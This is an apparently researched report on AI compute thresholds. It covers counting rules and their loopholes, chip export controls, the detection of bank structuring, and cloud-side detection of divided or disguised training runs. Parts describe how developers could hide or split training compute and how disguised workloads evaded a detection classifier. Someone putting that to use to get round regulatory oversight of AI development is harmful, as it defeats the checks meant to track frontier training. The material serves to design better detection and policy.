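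Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about combined models. They consider a developer that joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a single mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each input. Under the Commission's rule for reused weights, the total is 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25, because joining models mostly brings existing abilities together rather than creating new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by surrounding one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and would reconsider if regulators saw this happen. A sum is the safer legal default when capability cannot be tested in advance, though it exaggerates what the combined model can do.

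To limit paperwork, the study would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Some of these operations matter more than their size suggests. The Allen Institute for AI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train its Tülu 405B model to prefer better answers, compared with some 4 × 10^25 for the original training. This stage still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

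### Two estimates of one total

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. The Commission accepts either approach, while Erben and colleagues would require both. The hardware-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's rated speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed that the chips achieved. (N here has nothing to do with the parameter count in the earlier formula.) For example, 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed for 18 days perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

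Utilisation is often the weakest part of the estimate. Language model training typically runs at 20% to 60% of the chips' rated speed, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, can only estimate that this run used between 3.1 × 10^24 and 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips also run at different speeds for different number formats, and an estimate based on the wrong format can be off by a factor of two.

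The parameter-based estimate is the 6 × N × D formula from the opening section, except that for a mixture of experts N includes only the parameters active on each input. It works well for conventional models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation. Unlike many records of chip use, the estimate can also be broken down by training stage. But it depends on the developer's own description of the model and data.

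Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that parameter-based and hardware-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with considerable variation. They cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two. They propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. If the parameter-based estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate is 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25, just over the European threshold.

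A developer free to choose its method might report only the lower of these estimates. Reporting both would show the regulator how far apart they are. A large difference could have an innocent explanation, such as poor records or an unusual design, but it might also mean that the developer left a training stage out of one calculation.

### Capability that the count does not capture

A model can be more capable than an accurate total of its training compute suggests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more capability from less counted training compute, and suggests how the law could adjust for each.

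The simplest case is fine-tuning, which Executive Order 14110 neither included nor excluded. One proposal would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one stage or several. This would spare routine adjustments, which typically use less than 1%. The 15% figure comes from a scaling law for pre-training. Chance variation in a model's prediction error is about 1%, so an improvement must reach 2% to give confidence that it is real. Under the scaling law, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which the proposal rounds up to 15%.

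This calculation estimates how much more training it takes to detectably improve a model in general. It does not estimate how much fine-tuning it takes to make a model more dangerous at a particular task, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on certain tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. California and New York have since avoided this problem by counting fine-tuning compute with no minimum percentage.

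They also consider distillation and two related techniques that reuse an existing model to help train a new one. They estimate that these techniques can reduce the compute required by up to a factor of ten, and propose lowering the threshold for such models by the same factor, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Alternatively, the law could cover any model that learned from one above the threshold, even if the developer never released the original.

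The tenfold figure is near the top of a wide range. In one of their own comparisons, the best distilled models matched others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Several of their other examples measure how much smaller the new model is, not how much compute its training saved. The alternative rule is sounder because it does not depend on a general estimate of savings, although a regulator would have to find out which model the developer used as a teacher.

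Expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the result. If the compute behind the original weights counts toward the total, as it does under the Commission's guidelines, a developer cannot reset the count to zero by expanding a model. But expansion can use less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch, by 20% to 76% in the estimates that Pistillo and Villalobos collect. They suggest lowering the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or even 2 × 10^24. Many of the estimates come from small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and may not hold for much larger ones.

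Their last technique uses more compute during inference, when the trained model answers a request. A model that generates many attempts and selects the best can perform like one with more training. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, with larger effects in mathematics and programming. They would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and count it towards the threshold.

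Their example shows how rough the conversion is. It raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request, which is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), not the three they report. They also note that each answer becomes more expensive, so developers may have little reason to use this method just to avoid a threshold. Whoever runs the model can decide how much inference to use, so the same weights would have different totals depending on who runs them.

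Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of these savings come from experiments designed for other purposes. The figures are too uncertain to write into law, but they help to separate two problems. If a total leaves out some operations, a better counting rule can include them. But a counting rule isn't enough when a technique gets more capability from each operation, because the regulator would have to know which technique the developer used and how much compute it saved for that model. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold handles this second problem better, because the Commission can judge the model's capabilities and impact directly.

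### What happened when chip makers designed below a limit

US export controls show how companies respond to a technical threshold and what happens when officials change the measure. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score was calculated from the chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processed.

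Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For Chinese customers, the company produced the A800, which processed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. This was lawful, as is training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the European threshold, but the chips gave up little of what BIS wanted to restrict. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a case that Erben and colleagues mention. When a rule covers only products with two features, a designer can keep the more valuable feature and reduce the other. New York's abandoned cost test had the same weakness.

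In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. BIS also introduced "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, to stop buyers from replacing restricted large chips with many small ones. A chip that scores 4,800 on 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If a designer divides it into three equal chips, each scores 1,600, but the density is still 6. The new rule restricted chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92, so it covered all three.

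A density limit works against splitting because dividing a chip doesn't change its density. Counting all the compute behind a model's weights has a similar advantage, because dividing the training among jobs or companies doesn't change the total. The density rule still needed a minimum score to exempt small chips, and six chips scoring 800 each would have fallen below it.

Nvidia also designed a chip to fall just under the new limits. The H20, its next chip for China, scored about 2,370, just below a further limit of 2,400 that applied to chips of lower density. It had less than half the A100's processing score, so this redesign gave up much more of the performance that the rule measured. The H20 kept fast memory, which is useful for inference, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export this chip to China too. The better measure meant that avoiding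 the limits required a larger loss of performance, but it also shifted effort towards qualities that it didn't cover.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used a measure closer to a bank's. It would have let a recipient in most countries import chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Because the limit applied to a year's shipments, a buyer could not have avoided it by placing many small orders. But the rule would have depended heavily on how it defined a recipient, since each company that counted separately would have had its own allowance, and these shipments did not count towards the limits for whole countries. A yearly total per customer would be a poor threshold for AI models, because it would include chips or compute used for unrelated work. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding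 the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it, so there is no record of how well the yearly cap would have worked.

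## How banks and authorities detect structuring

To detect structuring, a US bank has to search weeks of records for a pattern and then judge why the customer produced it. For a currency transaction report (CTR), it only has to look at one business day's cash.

### From a deposit to an investigation

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop deposits $9,500 in cash on a Monday, $8,800 that Thursday, $9,200 the following Tuesday and $9,400 that Friday. He has deposited $36,900 within 12 days, and the bank does not have to file a CTR.

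The bank records each deposit's date, branch, amount and account. It has to group these records by customer, for example by taxpayer number, because the owner may use several branches and accounts. A program then compares the grouped records with the bank's monitoring rules. FFIEC's sample filters for cash include one for transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another for smaller transactions, for example of $3,000, that reach a total such as $30,000 over 15 days. All four of the owner's deposits fall between $7,000 and $10,000, so the program sends the bank's staff an alert to review the account.

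Alerts can come from employees and law enforcement as well as from software. A teller may notice the owner asking how much he can deposit without paperwork. A grand jury subpoena about a customer should lead the bank to review the account, although FFIEC notes that receiving one does not by itself require a SAR.

An analyst then looks for an ordinary explanation. The owner may simply be banking his takings if most of the shop's customers pay in cash, but $36,900 in cash is hard to explain if most pay by card. The IRS's *Structuring* (2025), the US tax agency's manual for examiners, gives other innocent reasons for small transactions. A store may make several deposits a day because its insurance policy limits how much cash it can keep on the premises. A customer may wire $12,000 as three transfers of $4,000 because a temporary offer cuts the fee to $20 for transfers below $4,500, so he pays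 $60 instead of the $100 fee for a single transfer.

The shop's books would help most. IRS examiners, who inspect non-bank businesses such as check cashers, compare the cash a business had available with the cash it deposited. If the furniture shop took in anything from $6,000 to $15,000 between deposits but never deposited more than $9,500, the insurance policy would not explain the pattern. A bank analyst usually sees only the deposits, so they have to ask the customer or guess.

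A bank must file a SAR, even without proof, if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. An amount near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, as guidance from the federal supervisor of credit unions confirms (NCUA, 2025). After filing, the bank keeps watching the account and reports again if the activity continues.

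Banks and other institutions cited structuring in 1.25 million of the 4.8 million SARs they filed in fiscal year 2025, or about 26%, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. One SAR can cite several kinds of activity, so many of these reports may be mainly about something else. SARs also record suspicions, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the customers were structuring.

The SAR goes into a database that investigators can search. An investigator who already suspects the shop owner of tax fraud might enter his name and find the bank's SAR alongside one from a company that sold him money orders. Neither company would have known about the other's report. Most useful SARs seem to help this way, by adding to an existing case. FinCEN reports that 88.6% of the investigations the IRS's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025 had a filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% started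 from one. Almost ten times as many of those cases started from SARs as from CTRs.

### How far back a bank has to look

Banks need systems that can detect two basic forms of structuring. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), FinCEN's reply to an institution that asked how far it had to go in checking for structuring across several days, describes both. In the first, a customer deposits sums such as $9,900 on different days. In the second, one or more customers make several transactions at one or more branches, on one day or over a longer period.

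The ruling requires institutions to monitor transactions in proportion to their risk, which depends on their products, locations and customers, because monitoring systems cannot be "one size fits all". It does not specify a number of days or deposits, so a rural credit union and a money transmitter near a border crossing can use very different rules.

This vagueness helps detection, because every customer can find out that the CTR total restarts each business day, but only the bank's staff should know whether its monitoring program looks back five days or ninety. FFIEC suggests reviewing 30, 60 or 90 days of records of money orders and cashier's checks bought with cash, and looking for the same buyers, the same payees or consecutive serial numbers. A bank can also find signs of structuring that took place elsewhere. For example, a customer may deposit money orders that someone bought with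 cash at several shops. According to FFIEC, the typical signs are sequential numbers within groups totalling less than $10,000 or $3,000, similar handwriting, or the same small stamp on each.

A bank can choose a rule that rarely produces an alert, and FinCEN relies on examiners to catch this. IRS examiners check whether a business has a method for detecting structuring, then test it against their own sample of transactions. If the business has many agents, they check whether headquarters can detect a customer who goes from one agent to the next. They also trace cancelled transactions, in case an employee replaced a large one with another just below a reporting limit. They treat any structuring the business missed as a possible sign of a weak program.

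The IRS manual calls structuring "perfect" when a customer spreads a sum over separate institutions and none of them has to file a CTR. Structuring is "imperfect" when the customer uses several agents of one company, and the company's central computer adds the payments together and reports them.

### Threshold rules and the base rate

A threshold rule is simple to build. The bank chooses a type of transaction, a range of amounts and a number of days. A program then groups the matching transactions by customer, counts or totals them, and produces an alert when the result passes a limit. Analysts can explain the alert easily, and examiners can test the rule by rerunning it.

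The limits are easy to get wrong. FFIEC gives the example of a bank whose structuring filter flags customers only when their cash transactions exceed $10,000 in one day. That filter catches customers for whom the bank already files a CTR and misses those who stay just below the threshold. To prevent such mistakes, FFIEC expects banks to document why they chose each limit, restrict who can change it, and have the system tested independently.

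Some systems compare customers with their own past or with similar customers instead of using a fixed limit. Comparing a customer only with its own past can miss unusual activity that began when the account opened. For example, a check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers. If one has always deposited large amounts of cash, its latest deposit fits its history, but a comparison with other check-cashing businesses would show that the deposit is unusual.

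*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash*, a 2024 conference paper, describes financial institutions as adept at detecting structured deposits and notes that criminals prefer to avoid structuring by mixing their cash with the takings of restaurants or concert venues. Institutions may well be good at detecting crude patterns such as repeated deposits of $9,900, but the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) can't confirm this, because a customer whom every bank misses never appears in one.

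Even a rule that catches nearly everyone produces mostly false alerts when few customers are structuring. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and 1 in 1,000 of them structures. Its rule catches 90% of those 100 people, which makes 90 correct alerts. It also flags 2% of the other 99,900 customers, which makes 1,998 false ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, or 4.3%, are correct. In general,

share of alerts that are correct = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

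where p is the share of customers who structure, s the share of them whom the rule catches, and f the share of other customers whom it flags by mistake. The table changes one of these figures at a time.

| Case, for 100,000 customers | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 structures; the rule catches 90% and flags 2% of the others | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| The rule catches all of them | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
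| The rule flags 1% of the others | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| The rule flags 0.1% of the others | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Only 1 in 10,000 structures | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Catching the last ten structurers hardly raises the share of correct alerts, but flagging fewer innocent customers raises it a lot. This is why the analyst's review matters so much. If analysts keep 90% of the correct alerts and dismiss 95% of the false ones, about 81 correct and 100 false alerts remain, so 45% of the resulting SARs are right. To do this well, analysts need information that the rule did not use, such as what the business sells. If they only look at the same four deposits again, they will tend to repeat the program's mistakes.

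### Bunching just below a line

Economists can detect threshold avoidance without judging any single customer. If people change their behaviour to stay below a threshold, more transactions than expected appear just under it. Economists call this pattern bunching. They first studied it in taxes, where people report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins.

To run the test, an analyst sorts transactions into narrow bands by size and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands close to the threshold. The curve estimates how many transactions each omitted band would contain if nobody were avoiding the threshold, and the analyst subtracts this estimate from the real count. Suppose a bank's records contain 1,000 cash deposits between $9,500 and $10,000, while the curve predicts 400. The excess is 600, so about 60% of the deposits in that band are probably there because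 of the threshold, though the test can't identify which ones.

*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) applies the test to public purchasing in Colombia, where a contract's estimated value determines which procedure an agency has to follow. As contract value increases, the number of contracts stays flat or falls smoothly until about 5% below each threshold, then rises sharply, and drops sharply just above the threshold. At the threshold for small purchases, the estimated excess is 49,631 contracts (standard error 2,076), or 86% of all contracts in the last 5% below the threshold. At the higher threshold for tenders, the excess is 3,157 contracts, or 63%.

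Some of this bunching breaks no rule. At the small-purchase threshold, 12,561 contracts had an estimated value exactly equal to the limit, which Colombian law allows. Without them, the excess is still 37,070 contracts, or 82% of those remaining near the threshold. A US bank would face a similar problem with deposits of exactly $10,000, which do not require a CTR, because some people choose that amount only because it is a round number.

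The method's main assumption is that the curve would run smoothly through the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. That may not hold when people favor round numbers. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) notes that whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the kind of transaction. It seems safer for transfers in odd amounts than for cash, which people like to deposit in thousands.

Cash also differs from contracts in the gap that should appear above the threshold. An official who lowers a contract's value moves one contract from just above the threshold to just below it, so the excess below should roughly match the gap above. *Discretion at the Margin* includes a version of the test that widens the range above the threshold until the two match. A depositor who splits $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000 adds three transactions below $10,000 and removes one far above it. The gap is then smaller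 than the excess and spread over a wide range, so an investigator can't use one to check the other. A depositor who splits the money into $4,000 pieces adds nothing just under $10,000, so the test does not detect him.

The test measures a whole population, so it suits an authority that wants to compare institutions. *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice* (Nershi, 2024) applied it to transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges, where exchanging cryptocurrency worth 1,000 dollars or euros or more for government-issued money triggered checks on the customer. The paper found significant signs that users adjusted the size of their transactions to avoid the checks. An authority could use the size of the excess to decide which exchanges to inspect first.

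*Searching for Smurfs* applies the idea to the secret limits that trigger a bank's own alerts. An unexplained excess just below one of these limits would suggest that launderers had learned where it was, from an employee or by trial and error, and the bank would have good reason to change it.

### Money that fans out and in again

Rules that add up each customer's transactions work poorly against smurfing. If ten people each pay $3,000 into their own accounts and pass the money on to an organiser, none of the ten looks unusual, so a bank has to look at how the accounts are connected to see the pattern.

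Graph methods treat each account as a point and each payment as a link. Researchers look for two patterns in particular. In scatter-gather, one account sends money to many intermediaries, who all pass it to the same destination. In gather-scatter, many accounts pay into one, which pays many others. Banks see such patterns. FinCEN, in an analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling, describes structured cash transactions and "funnel accounts" that received money from numerous people.

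Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, give every account a score for how closely its surroundings resemble scatter-gather. The basic version works as follows:

1. Take an account A and find its direct contacts, meaning the accounts it has exchanged payments with. Then find the accounts two steps away, which have dealt with those contacts but not with A.
2. Calculate what share of the possible links between the direct contacts and the accounts two steps away exist. In smurfing this share is high, because every intermediary pays the same destination.
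3. Calculate what share of the possible links within each of these two groups exist. In smurfing this share is low, because the intermediaries have no business with each other.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2. The score lies between −1 and 1.

If A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E but not each other, then all three possible links to E exist and none of the three possible links among B, C and D exists. The score is 1 − 0 = 1. If B and C also pay each other, one of those three links among the intermediaries exists, and the score falls to 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

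An analyst can explain this score in a SAR more easily than a neural network's output. But innocent payments can produce the same pattern. An employer whose three workers all rent from one landlord also scores 1, because the method ignores the amounts and dates of payments. The method also relies on payments between accounts. A cash deposit has no sending account, so the method can track smurfs when they pass the money on, but not when they deposit the cash.

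Deprez and colleagues used two kinds of artificial data because real bank data is too sensitive to share. For the first kind, they generated 66 random networks, each starting with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 accounts, and inserted smurfing schemes into them. They compared their score with FlowScope and AutoAudit, two existing methods for finding smurfs. They also fed the scores of each account and its neighbours into a decision tree, a model that learns a series of yes-or-no questions from examples marked as laundering.

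With the decision tree, about 98% of the ten highest-ranked accounts were involved in laundering. In the smallest networks, 40% to 74% of all accounts were involved, which makes this result less impressive. Accuracy depended heavily on how the scheme was disguised. When the researchers looked for one type of scheme at a time, the top ten were 78% correct for schemes with no connection to the rest of the network, 65% for schemes that added new intermediary accounts, and 34% for schemes that used existing accounts that had ordinary payments of their own, as real smurfs' accounts often do.

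The second kind of data came from an IBM simulator that models people, companies and banks, with laundering in a small share of transactions. The smaller dataset has about 515,000 accounts and 5 million transactions, and the larger one has about 2 million accounts and 176 million transactions. AutoAudit ran out of memory on both. The researchers also tested two versions of GraphSAGE, a neural network that learns from labeled examples. One version used only the number of links each account had, and the other also used amounts, currencies and numbers of transactions. The table shows how many of the 1,000 accounts each method ranked highest were launderers, defined as accounts with more than 10% of their transactions being laundering.

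| Method | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Picking accounts at random | 4 | 2 |
| FlowScope | 4 | 3 |
| GARG-AML score alone | 16 | Under 10 |
| Best GARG-AML version with a decision tree | 175 | 38 |
| GraphSAGE, links only | 40 | 27 |
| GraphSAGE with amounts and other details | 717 | 480 |

These counts include every kind of laundering in the simulation, although GARG-AML is designed to detect only smurfing. Even so, the amounts and other details seem to be far more informative than the shape of the network alone. A real bank should not expect 717 correct accounts out of 1,000, because it knows only about the launderers it has already found, while GraphSAGE learned from complete and accurate labels. A model can also learn patterns in the simulated data that don't occur in real laundering.

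The base rate also matters here. When the researchers counted an account as laundering only if more than half its transactions were laundering, about 40 of the 2 million accounts in the larger dataset (0.002%) met the definition. The best version of GARG-AML placed two of them in its top 1,000.

All these results are for detectors with access to every payment. When Deprez and colleagues limited the data to one bank's own customers, it covered on average only 7% of each customer's surrounding network, and detection was no longer reliable. Combining the records of the 50 largest simulated banks raised that share to 42%, which was enough to match the modest performance achieved with the full network.

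### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

Statistical methods can't make up for a program that doesn't read the right records. In 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced deposit machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately, so the customer could send it elsewhere within minutes. A machine accepted up to 200 notes at a time, which could total A$20,000 in A$100 notes, and the bank set no daily limit on deposits. Australian law requires banks to report each cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency.

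The bank's software at first reported the large deposits correctly. In November 2012 the bank introduced a new transaction code for some deposits at the machines, but did not update the reporting program to look for it. The error lasted until September 2015, and in that time the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time, about 95% of those due for the machines. The deposits were worth about A$625 million.

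AUSTRAC sued the bank in August 2017. Each unreported deposit was large enough to require a report by itself, so the failure was in the bank's data rather than in how it aggregated deposits. The bank had records of these deposits and could have found the error by comparing the number of large deposits at its machines with the number of reports it had filed.

The case also involved failures that the coding error does not explain. The bank's automatic monitoring did not work as intended on 778,370 accounts, so it could miss suspicious patterns. AUSTRAC alleged that even where staff suspected structuring or laundering, the bank sometimes reported it late or not at all, and let customers keep using their accounts without proper checks. The bank's own rules required it to assess the machines' laundering risk before introducing them, but it did not do so until 2015, three years after they came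 into use. People at the bank lacked the will, or at least the attention, to ask how criminals might use a machine that accepted A$20,000 in cash at a time, which they could have done without better software. In June 2018 the bank admitted breaking the law and agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million, which the Federal Court approved that month.

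## How a divided training run could be detected

Banks look for structuring in records they already keep. Cloud companies keep similar records about the computers they rent out, and can use them to estimate how much computing a customer did, without reading the customer's code or data. It is harder to infer what the computing was for, and harder still to establish that several jobs trained one model.

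### What a cloud company can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six companies to find out what they record.

| Record | Does the company collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
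| Hardware reserved and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service running | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some companies do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No | The company normally cannot inspect these |

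Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but they give only an upper limit on how much computing a customer did. Suppose a customer reserves 20,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days. At full speed the chips would perform 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. If measurements on the chips show that they ran at 40% of that speed, they performed about 4.1 × 10^25. Any one model may have taken fewer operations than that, because the customer may have used some of them for other work.

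A company would recognise training by how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic to the outside. Serving a finished model, by contrast, involves exchanging data with users all day.

### Seferis and Fist's proposal

Seferis and Fist build a detection scheme on these records. It rests on five assumptions:

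1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic, energy use and chip utilisation while respecting the customer's privacy.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a regulator, using coded identifiers instead of names.
5. Developers want to finish a new frontier model within about 18 months.

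Heim and colleagues' findings largely support the second assumption. Cloud companies today do only part of what the fourth describes, and Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, since several jurisdictions would have to cooperate. The fifth sets their standard of success, which is to make hidden training take at least three years rather than to make it impossible, because by then the frontier will have moved on.

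Their first procedure, Algorithm 1, sorts individual jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the cloud company classifies it as training. Otherwise the company compares three figures with fixed limits:

- **C**, the total number of operations.
- **R**, the rate, which is the total divided by the job's duration.
- **B**, the speed at which the machines can exchange data with each other.

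A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, one that reaches only one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training". Several jobs may add up to one large run, so the limit C for a single job has to be well below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations when the threshold is 10^26. They would set R low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three to four years, and B at about the speed of the best connections between AI chips.

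The second procedure, Algorithm 2, covers all of one customer's jobs except those classed as non-training. The company groups jobs that ran one after another and adds up their compute. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, D. It then combines the two kinds of group. If any group reaches the legal threshold or the rate limit, the company marks the customer for inspection.

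The table shows six invented jobs run by one customer. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and R is 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the rate that would reach the threshold in three and a half years.

| Job | Period | Total (FLOP) | Rate (FLOP per second) | Fast connections? | Result of Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to March | 4 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^18 | Yes | Training |
| 2 | April and May | 3 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^18 | Yes | Training |
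| 3 | June and July | 2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^18 | Yes | Training |
| 4 | June and July | 2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^18 | Yes | Training |
| 5 | All year | 5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^17 | No | Potentially training |
| 6 | Ten days in August | 3 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^17 | No | Non-training |

Jobs 1, 2 and 3 ran in sequence and total 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If jobs 3 and 4 exchanged more than D, the company adds job 4, and the new total of 1.1 × 10^26 leads to an inspection. Job 5, which might be a model serving users, ran at the same time as the others but exchanged no data with them, so the company does not add it. Job 6 is excluded at the first stage.

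### How the rate limit and the totals perform

Seferis and Fist reason from their assumptions and report no experiment on real or simulated records. Their main argument is that a customer can disguise a job only by adding to it, for example with fake traffic or pointless calculations, and cannot remove the operations that training needs. This is convincing for the total number of operations but weaker for the speed of the connections, since some training methods need much less communication than others. However, a job that reaches C is potentially training even if its connections are slow.

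In the example, the company would not have had to wait for the totals, because job 1 alone ran at more than five times the rate limit. Any sequence of jobs that reaches 10^26 FLOP within three and a half years must include at least one job at or above R, because the average rate of a sequence cannot exceed the rate of its fastest job. The rate limit therefore works even when a cloud company sees only part of the sequence. A customer who splits training between two companies may stay below the threshold at both, but still has to compute fast enough to finish. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that companies estimate rates as well as totals.

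The difficulty is that many customers would reach that rate. About 900 chips, each running at a full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, perform 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. With chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, the same assumptions give about 38,000. Either way, the rate limit would apply to customers with a small fraction of the hardware needed for a normal frontier run, such as a company that serves a chatbot or a laboratory that simulates molecules. For the European threshold of 10^25 operations, the corresponding limit would be about 90 chips.

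Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because, in their view, only a few companies can afford frontier training and a few unnecessary inspections would not cost much. But a limit of 900 chips also flags customers who could never afford frontier training. Setting R by the 18 months in their fifth assumption would raise the limit only to about 2,100 chips. Most flagged customers would be innocent, as with alerts about cash, so the rate limit is better for choosing whose totals to check than for deciding whom to inspect.

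The totals are more selective, but a company can only calculate them if it knows which jobs to add. Algorithm 2 runs separately for each customer, so if one developer uses two accounts and nobody connects them, each account has its own total. The test for parallel jobs could avoid part of this problem if the company ran it on all customers' jobs together, because the exchange of data between jobs would connect the accounts. Seferis and Fist do not propose this, and it would still miss jobs run in sequence.

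A high total does not prove that the jobs trained one model either. A customer who trained four unrelated models in jobs 1 to 4 could also be flagged if jobs 3 and 4 exchanged data for some other reason. An inspector would have to find out whether each job started from an earlier job's weights. The inspector could look for a clue in the traffic, since a job that continues training a model must first load its weights, which take up 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. But other large files move between jobs too, so the inspector would need the developer's training records to settle the question.

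Algorithm 2 would also be slow if a company ran it exactly as written, because it examines every possible group of jobs. Forty jobs form about 1.1 trillion groups, and each additional job doubles that number. Seferis and Fist do not discuss a shortcut, but for total compute there is a simple one. If any sequence of non-overlapping jobs reaches the threshold, the sequence with the largest total does too, so the company only has to find that one. It can sort the jobs by finishing time and go through them once, calculating for each job j:

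best(j) = max(best(j − 1), c(j) + best(p))

Here c(j) is the compute used by job j, and p is the last job that finished before j started. The first term is the largest total without job j, and the second is the largest total that includes it. Parallel jobs that exchange more than D can count as one job. In the example, jobs 3 and 4 become a single job of 4 × 10^25, and the largest total is again 1.1 × 10^26. Checking the rate of a sequence requires checking only its fastest job.

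### Telling training from other work

Workload classification could reduce the false alarms by showing which flagged customers are training models. Heim and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead a cloud company to report an innocent customer to a regulator.

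*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. There have since been two small-scale tests.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies training from nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs of training, model use and other work on nine chip models. The classifier labelled 98.2% of half-minute recordings correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training recordings and mistook 3.06% of the others for training.

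That error rate applies to a single half-minute recording, whereas the jobs that matter last for weeks. A day contains 2,880 half-minutes, so a job that is not training would produce about 88 false labels a day at the average rate. A cloud company could disregard these by flagging a job only if most of its recordings look like training. This works well if the errors are spread evenly over all jobs, but badly if they come from a few unusual kinds of work that the classifier would get wrong day after day.

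Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. To simulate a disguise that a regulator had never seen, they trained the classifier on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but in the hardest case, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it detected only 43% of the training. Training on several chips at once was easier to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6%, because communication between the chips gives the classifier more evidence. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, although their largest machines had eight chips and a frontier run uses thousands of such machines.

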